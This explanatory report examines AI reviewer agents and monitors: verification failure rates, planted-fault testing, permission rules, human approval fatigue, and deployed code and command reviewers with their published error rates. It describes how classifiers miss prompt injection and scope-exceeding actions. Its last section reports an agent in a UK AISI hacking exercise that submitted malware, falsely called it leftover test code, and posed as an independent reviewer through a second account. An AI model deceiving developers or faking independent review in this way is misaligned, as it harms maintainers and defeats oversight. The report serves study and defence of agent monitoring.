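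The fault probably changed none of the 12 outcomes. The GPT reviewer returned a real judgement every time and rejected every attempt, so a working Claude reviewer couldn't have produced a unanimous approval. But the fault meant that even a successful attempt could not have been approved. The unanimity rule did help, because Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, calling one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". Xu and colleagues write that a single reviewer would have announced a solution three times. That is true of Gemini, but GPT alone would have announced none. No expert has checked the three disputed proofs.

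The system also mishandled the rejections. It kept a library of lemmas, small proven results for later attempts to build on, and collected them from reviews as well as from proofs. One reviewer had shown that a proof's arithmetic gave 4/9, not the claimed 5/8. The library stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that it came from a rebuttal of a failed proof. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews, and 12 percent of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one of them. The paper doesn't show that they misled anyone, but a pipeline that stores review comments should also record what each comment was about.

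### "Cannot verify" as a verdict

A reviewer that has read the work but lacks the means to check it should be able to answer "cannot verify". If it must choose between "approve" and "reject", its wrong answers will count as false approvals or false rejections. "Cannot verify" also needs a different response from a rejection or a crash. Rejected work goes back to the author, an unverifiable claim needs a source, a tool or a person to check it, and a crashed reviewer needs to be restarted or replaced.

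*FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking the work of financial agents, has a gate with three outcomes. It accepts a claim only if every required check passes, and rejects it only if a fixed rule or calculation proves a violation. If a required check can't finish, or no check applies, it abstains. It also abstains if only a language model's output suggests an error, because that isn't proof. Such a gate would abstain on the sales report, because nobody had given it the spreadsheet.

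A third verdict, "not enough information", also needs careful records. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) shows that this verdict can come either from the judge or from the rules a program applies to the judge's reply. The rules are meant to ensure that each verdict rests on a passage of evidence, but across ten judges they removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In 27 cases, the judge's overall verdict contradicted its assessment of every passage, and the program discarded the reply. Following the passage assessments would have given the right answer in 19 of those cases. The final accuracy figures made the judge look too cautious, and the real cause became clear only from recording the verdict before and after the program applied the rules.

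A model may not answer "cannot verify" when it should, even if it has that option. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models tended to give a wrong answer when the material was insufficient, while small ones sometimes abstained when they had all they needed. A model's stated confidence wasn't a reliable guide. Ordinary code can decide some of the clearest cases instead. For example, the gate can check the log and record "cannot verify" for the sales figure if the reviewer never opened the spreadsheet, whatever the reviewer wrote.

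### How often verification fails

Cemri and colleagues attribute 23.5 percent of multi-agent failures to task verification: incorrect verification (9.1 percent), missing or incomplete verification (8.2 percent) and ending the task too early (6.2 percent). Only the first two, which total 17.3 percent, describe a faulty check.

These are shares of all the failures found in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs, so they don't mean that 23.5 percent of runs had a verification problem. The study also didn't count how many bad outputs the verifiers saw, so the shares don't give a false approval rate. OpenAI's o1 model assigned most of the labels, and it found about 77 percent of the failures that human experts had marked in a test sample. The systems ran on models from 2025 and earlier.

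Systems with an explicit verifier generally had fewer failures. Adding a check of the overall goal to ChatDev, a simulated software company, improved its task success by 15.6 percent.

A pipeline can also fail after a correct verdict. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification of failures, includes "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem but nothing happens as a result. The nearest category in the older study is incorrect verification, which would wrongly place the fault in the verification step. In the sabotaged coding pipelines that McAllister and colleagues tested, the reviewer had objected in most of the cases where bad code got through.

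### Measuring false approvals with planted faults

A developer can measure a reviewer's error rates by planting faults. The developer collects outputs known to be good, makes a copy of each with one deliberate fault, and sends both versions through the pipeline without marking which is which. The false approval rate is the share of faulty copies the reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of originals it rejects.

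The sample has to be fairly large. If 30 of 100 faulty outputs pass, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 21 to 40 percent. Even if none of the 100 pass, it could be as high as 3 percent.

Planted faults are convenient because a program can generate them. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) used them to test judges of software design diagrams and reached the same conclusions as manual annotation about which models and prompts worked better. People still had to assess false alarms, ambiguous verdicts and kinds of defect that the program didn't generate. The method also works on the full record of an agent's actions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) injected faults into agent runs and collected 2,000 verdicts on 400 labelled records.

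The resulting rate can make a reviewer look better than it is, partly because a reviewer similar to the author tends to share the author's real mistakes. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review the code for computer chips, found that artificial faults concealed how many bugs the reviewers missed. It recommends using real defects where possible, and including both sound and faulty versions of the same items. Its main finding was that the reviewers seldom missed bugs but often rejected correct designs, the failure it considers most likely to make a reviewer unusable. A test with only faulty code would have made those reviewers look excellent. The reviewers improved most when they were asked for their reasoning before the verdict.

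Against a compromised author, a reviewer's average catch rate matters less than its rate for the type of error it catches least often. If the reviewer catches 95 percent of wrong totals but only 10 percent of figures taken from an outdated file, a developer should assume that an attacker will use outdated files. The test should also cover the whole gate, including the program that reads the verdict. Sending a correct proof of a known theorem through the three reviewers in *VIVA LA VIDA* would probably have shown that nothing could pass.

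### Permission rules outside the model

The reviewer will approve some bad outputs, however good the tests are. A pipeline can limit the damage by using ordinary code to decide which actions are allowed, regardless of the reviewer's verdict.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using an email database and 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. One agent researched each task, a reviewer called the Validator approved or refused it, and an Executor carried it out. In one set of trials, the researchers replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that approved everything. The Executor then carried out every unsafe action when it had no further protection, but none when it also checked each request against permission rules.

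The full protection combined a digital signature on each approval with a list of which actions were allowed on which data. The attacker in these trials held the signing key, and signatures alone stopped none of the attacks. The list alone stopped all of them. A signature shows that someone with the key issued the approval, but not that the action is permitted.

The perfect score may not carry over to a real company, whose rules will have gaps. In the main trials, the rules came from the same labels that defined which tasks were unsafe, so they could hardly fail. The researchers repeated the trials with a list of rules written without those labels and again saw no unsafe actions, but the same group had written both the list and the tasks.

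The rules also did not correct the Validator's other errors. In a second set of trials, the Validator was honest, but a retrieved document falsely claimed that the task already had approval. The Validator responded by refusing more tasks. It approved none of the unsafe ones but also refused 49 percent of the legitimate ones. Adding an agent that removed such claims before review cut those refusals to 7 percent. The Validator then approved 4 percent of the unsafe tasks, which the permission rules stopped. The false claims were blatant, so subtler ones might be harder to remove.

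Many harmful outputs come from actions an agent is allowed to take, so permission rules don't stop them. A rule can stop the sales agent from emailing outsiders or changing the accounts, but not from telling the manager that sales were $4.2 million, because reporting sales is its job.

### People as the last check

Many pipelines pass difficult or risky cases to a person. This works poorly if people approve nearly everything, and there is reason to expect they will. In the example, 15 of the 917.5 approved outputs are bad, so a person who reads them all will find a fault in about one of every 61. Someone who finds nothing wrong for hours will probably start to read less closely.

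*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of such supervision. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. When a model reviewed the actions first, people approved 46.1 percent of the excessive ones that reached them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and approved 66.8 percent of the excessive ones they saw.

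The third group mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions came back to it later. Too many prompts can't fully explain its high approval rate, since its members saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the first group. The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because the three designs differed in several ways and people who had chosen "never" didn't see the actions they had blocked. Nobody in the study faced a long queue of work that was almost all sound, but people who miss two fifths of the problems when 7 of 18 actions are excessive are unlikely to do better when only 1 in 61 has a problem.

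Reports from users are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and found that the way people reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. One practitioner refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route.

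A person's time is better spent on the outputs that the reviewer rejected or couldn't verify. In the example, 35 of the 82.5 rejected outputs are bad, so the person finds a real fault in more than two out of five and can recover the good work among the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests asking for extra confirmation when an action would be hard to undo. Checking rejected outputs won't reveal the 15 bad ones that the reviewer approved, so someone also has to check a random sample of approved outputs against their sources. A sample of 100 will contain only one or two bad outputs, but over many samples the company can estimate how many real errors reach its customers, which it can't do with planted faults.

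## Reviewer agents in deployed software development

Software companies already sell reviewer agents that do some of the checks people used to do. One kind reads a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the shared code. Another reads a command before a coding agent runs it. Most published error rates for these products come from the companies that make them. A few incidents in 2026 provide limited evidence of how reviewers perform outside tests.

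### Reviewing code changes

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other people can read and discuss before someone merges it into the main version. Many teams require at least one approval before a merge. GitHub, which hosts many teams' code, offers a reviewer agent called Copilot code review. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot by default only leaves comments, which don't count toward the required approvals.

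Since September 2026, Copilot has also been able to give approvals that count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature launched as a public preview and stays off unless an administrator turns it on. Administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this alone has no effect on merging. If someone adds new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

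Copilot reads the team's written review instructions along with the change, and it can use outside tools to look up, for example, the bug report the change is supposed to resolve. It doesn't see replies to its comments, so an author can't get it to drop an objection by replying, but it may also repeat a comment that people have already dealt with.

When reviewing a change, Copilot takes its instructions from the branch that contains the change, not from the code the team has already accepted. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. But it also lets the author of a change edit the instructions for its review, whereas an independent reviewer would take its instructions from somewhere the author couldn't edit. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes would do well to leave the instruction files off its list of permitted paths.

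In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the Copilot coding agent. A developer can also ask that agent to fix whatever the reviewer criticises. Copilot can therefore write, review and correct the same change, which raises the usual concern about errors that author and reviewer share. GitHub's announcement of the approval feature gives no false approval rate.

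### What a clean review means

OpenAI has published more about the code reviewer in Codex, its coding product. The reviewer can search all of a project's code and run it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with this access caught more of the serious faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

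They also chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They express the value of a comment as a formula. If P is the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves when it is correct, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm, then:

value of a comment = P·S − V − (1 − P)·F

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching the fault would save an hour, the comment is worth making when the reviewer is at least 21 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent for a fault that would waste ten minutes and falls to 1.5 percent for one that would waste 1,000 minutes. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave out many faults it suspects, so code that gets no comments may still have faults that the reviewer judged not worth a developer's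 time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Their figures mostly describe the comments the reviewer made. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46 percent of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53 percent of comments on code written by people. More than 80 percent of the reactions to comments were positive. None of these measures counts the faults the reviewer missed, so a reviewer could do well on all of them and still miss most of the faults.

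One test did measure missed faults, using problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of them even with little time to reason. But the test left out any fault the earlier version had missed, so it couldn't reveal faults that both versions miss. As the reviewer was given less time to reason, its performance also fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. This could be because the same model writes and reviews the code, and so makes the same errors in both roles, but the faults in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find.

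### Reviewing commands

Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a risky command. Users get tired of this and approve nearly everything, so Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a reviewer agent that answers in the user's place.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that allows routine actions without checking them, such as reading files and editing the project's own code, which people can inspect and undo later. Other actions, such as running programs or contacting outside services, mostly go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and can overrule it.

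The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier, and the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. When its engineers tried including both, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases. But without this information, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

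OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate reviewer agent steps in when the agent asks to do something outside those limits. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore trace the job number to its source, but it also reads any hostile text the tools brought back.

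Both products tell a blocked agent why it was blocked and instruct it to find a safer way. Auto mode hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Codex also distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe, so a broken reviewer is less likely to be mistaken for a strict one.

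Neither reviewer examines everything the agent does. If an agent puts a subtle bug into a file in its own project, no command reviewer reads the edit, and the code reviewer has to find it later. OpenAI's engineers say Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a scheming agent, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### The developers' own error rates

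The companies use several names for false rejections and false approvals, but the table uses only these two terms. The Codex figures come from Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

| Reviewer | Test material | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | False rejection | 0.4% |
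| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | False approval | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False approval | 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | False rejection | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond the request | False approval | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of hostile instructions, three categories | False approval | 0.7% |

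The two products faced different tests, so the table can't show which is better. Auto-review's false approval rate also depends on which categories of hostile instructions are counted. It rises from 0.7 percent to 9.8 percent when all of them are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

Anthropic calls its 17 percent miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. But it is based on just 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a pull request, and the classifier would accept this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

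The second stage caused many of these misses. The first stage alone let through 6.6 percent of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but let through 17 percent of the 52.

If one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms, each of which usually causes the user no more than a short delay. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead. An agent that kept trying after a block would get more of them through, so the limit on repeated denials matters.

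In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. This shows that Auto-review rarely gets in the way, but not that it catches harmful actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would have an even higher approval rate. The false rejection rate of 0.9 percent also relies on the assumption that people were right to approve the requests, and people approve nearly everything.

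### Comparing the reviewer with a person

Whether a false approval rate of 17 percent is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

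The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". A developer whose own database is at stake may check more carefully. In the earlier study, people supervising an agent through a simulated day were much more alert, approving two fifths of the excessive actions, while the testers approved six sevenths. Even so, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one Anthropic found. Users in ordinary work approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, though they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

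The published counts also show that the two reviewers' errors were only weakly correlated. The human testers and auto mode missed 110 of the same commands, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were unrelated. The correlation is about 0.09, far lower than the correlations between language models. But the testers caught so few commands of any kind that a person reviewing after auto mode would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. To add much, a second reviewer has to be attentive as well as make different errors from the first.

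Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work, a language model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

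Outsiders have also run some tests, though Anthropic arranged them and published the results. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used Apollo's findings to improve the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, but Anthropic's basic design withholds the agent's arguments from it.

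Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text in web pages and other material could make agents do something harmful. It ran 72 scenarios ten times against each model. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. We can infer little about the two reviewers from this comparison, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. They succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so the sandbox and Auto-review together prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

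### Todoist's stolen credential

In November 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of Todoist, a task-management app with more than 50 million users. Todoist confirms a security incident on its help pages, and TechRadar's *Todoist confirms data breach* summarises the company's report. The attacker used an employee's credentials to alter automated workflows in three code repositories, collected more credentials that way, and then downloaded data on about 6 percent of users. The company doesn't know how the attacker obtained the first credentials, but its leading theory is that malware infected an employee's device.

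The evidence about the company's AI reviewer is much weaker. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a little-known news site, describes posts on X by the chief executive, Amir Salihefendić. He reportedly wrote that the reviewer had treated the attacker's changes "like completely normal PRs", although it ran on some of the best models available. According to Faisal, the company's own report hadn't mentioned this.

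The article doesn't say whether the changes needed the reviewer's approval to take effect, so we can't tell whether the reviewer let an attacker through or only failed to raise an alarm. The reviewer was probably Doistbot, which *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) had described less than three weeks before the attack. Doistbot carried out about 4,500 reviews a month, and the company had built it to support human reviewers, not to replace them.

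Salihefendić blamed the reviewer's instructions, which didn't include a check for code that sends data out. The company added such a check on November 24, the day after it locked the attacker out, and he says the reviewer now detects such attempts. He also said the reviewer wasn't the root of the problem, because the changes came from a trusted developer's account. A reviewer that reads only the code can't detect that someone has stolen the account. It would have to confirm an unusual change with the developer another way, such as by phone, because the attacker controls the messages from the account.

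This failure should not be measured against the 4,500 successful reviews a month, because nearly all of those changes came from honest developers. If the attacker's changes were the only malicious ones the reviewer had ever seen, it failed on all of them. Nobody outside the company can calculate the reviewer's failure rate on malicious changes, and the company may not be able to either.

### A backdoor found and a fault missed

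Salihefendić also wrote that a junior developer would have noticed the attack. Nobody has tested that, and in a case from June 2026 a developer missed a backdoor that a coding agent found. According to an article from The Register reprinted by SoylentNews, a supposed recruiter asked the programmer Roman Imankulov to look at some faulty code. He had heard of such traps, so he put the code on a rented server and had the agent read it without running it. Almost at once, the agent warned him not to run the code because it contained a backdoor that would have given an attacker control as soon as he installed the project. Imankulov had skimmed the same file and thought it was the work of a sloppy programmer.

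Todoist's reviewer and Imankulov's agent both ran on Pi, an open coding agent, though probably with different models. The larger difference may be in their tasks. Imankulov wanted to know whether unfamiliar code was safe to run, while Todoist's reviewer was checking colleagues' daily work and had no instructions about data theft. The attacks also differed, so these two cases can't establish that the task was the cause. A developer could test this with little effort by giving the same reviewer the same malicious changes under each set of instructions.

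Imankulov's case is also unusual because a success became news. When a reviewer stops a bad change, someone normally closes the pull request and nobody writes about it. Published successes often come from the company selling the reviewer. Anthropic, for example, reports that auto mode stopped an agent from posting an internal report on a public site after an upload to a company drive had failed. Failures become public mainly when they cause harm. Collecting more such stories wouldn't produce an error rate, though a single failure would disprove a claim that reviewers always notice a certain kind of attack.

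A failure can also show that several checks missed the same thing. The essay *Your Pipeline Is Laundering* quotes Anthropic's April 2026 account of a fault in one of its products. The fault had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. The essay attributes this to an agent's wrong assumption, which carried through every later check. That is possible, but the quoted sentence only lists what the fault passed and gives no information about who wrote the code or why each check failed. The fault might equally have appeared only in rare conditions that none of the checks reproduced. These explanations call for different remedies, so the number of checks a fault passed is a poor guide to what a company should change.

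### Two accounts controlled by one agent

In July 2026, an author agent supplied a favourable review of its own pull request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had given the agent, which ran Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with full internet access and some of the model's safeguards switched off. SC Media reports that the agent wrongly concluded that a real programmer's project would lead it to its target, and submitted a pull request containing malware.

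Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the programmer. The agent changed the code, said that the harmful part was left over from private testing and kept pressing for a merge. It then used a second account to support the change, claiming to have reviewed it independently.

Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters that the two accounts had made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The programmer closed the pull request, and AISI's preliminary investigation found no evidence of harm.

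The agent could create any number of supporters, but it couldn't change what the original code did when Demir ran it. Its attempt to replace that code also shows why an approval should apply to one exact version of a change. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone pushes new code, but Copilot automatically reviews the new version only if the team has set it to.

AISI examined 122 runs of two such exercises and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Agents running Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took two. No language model was checking each action as it happened. AISI lists this among the factors that contributed to the incident and is now adding such a check.
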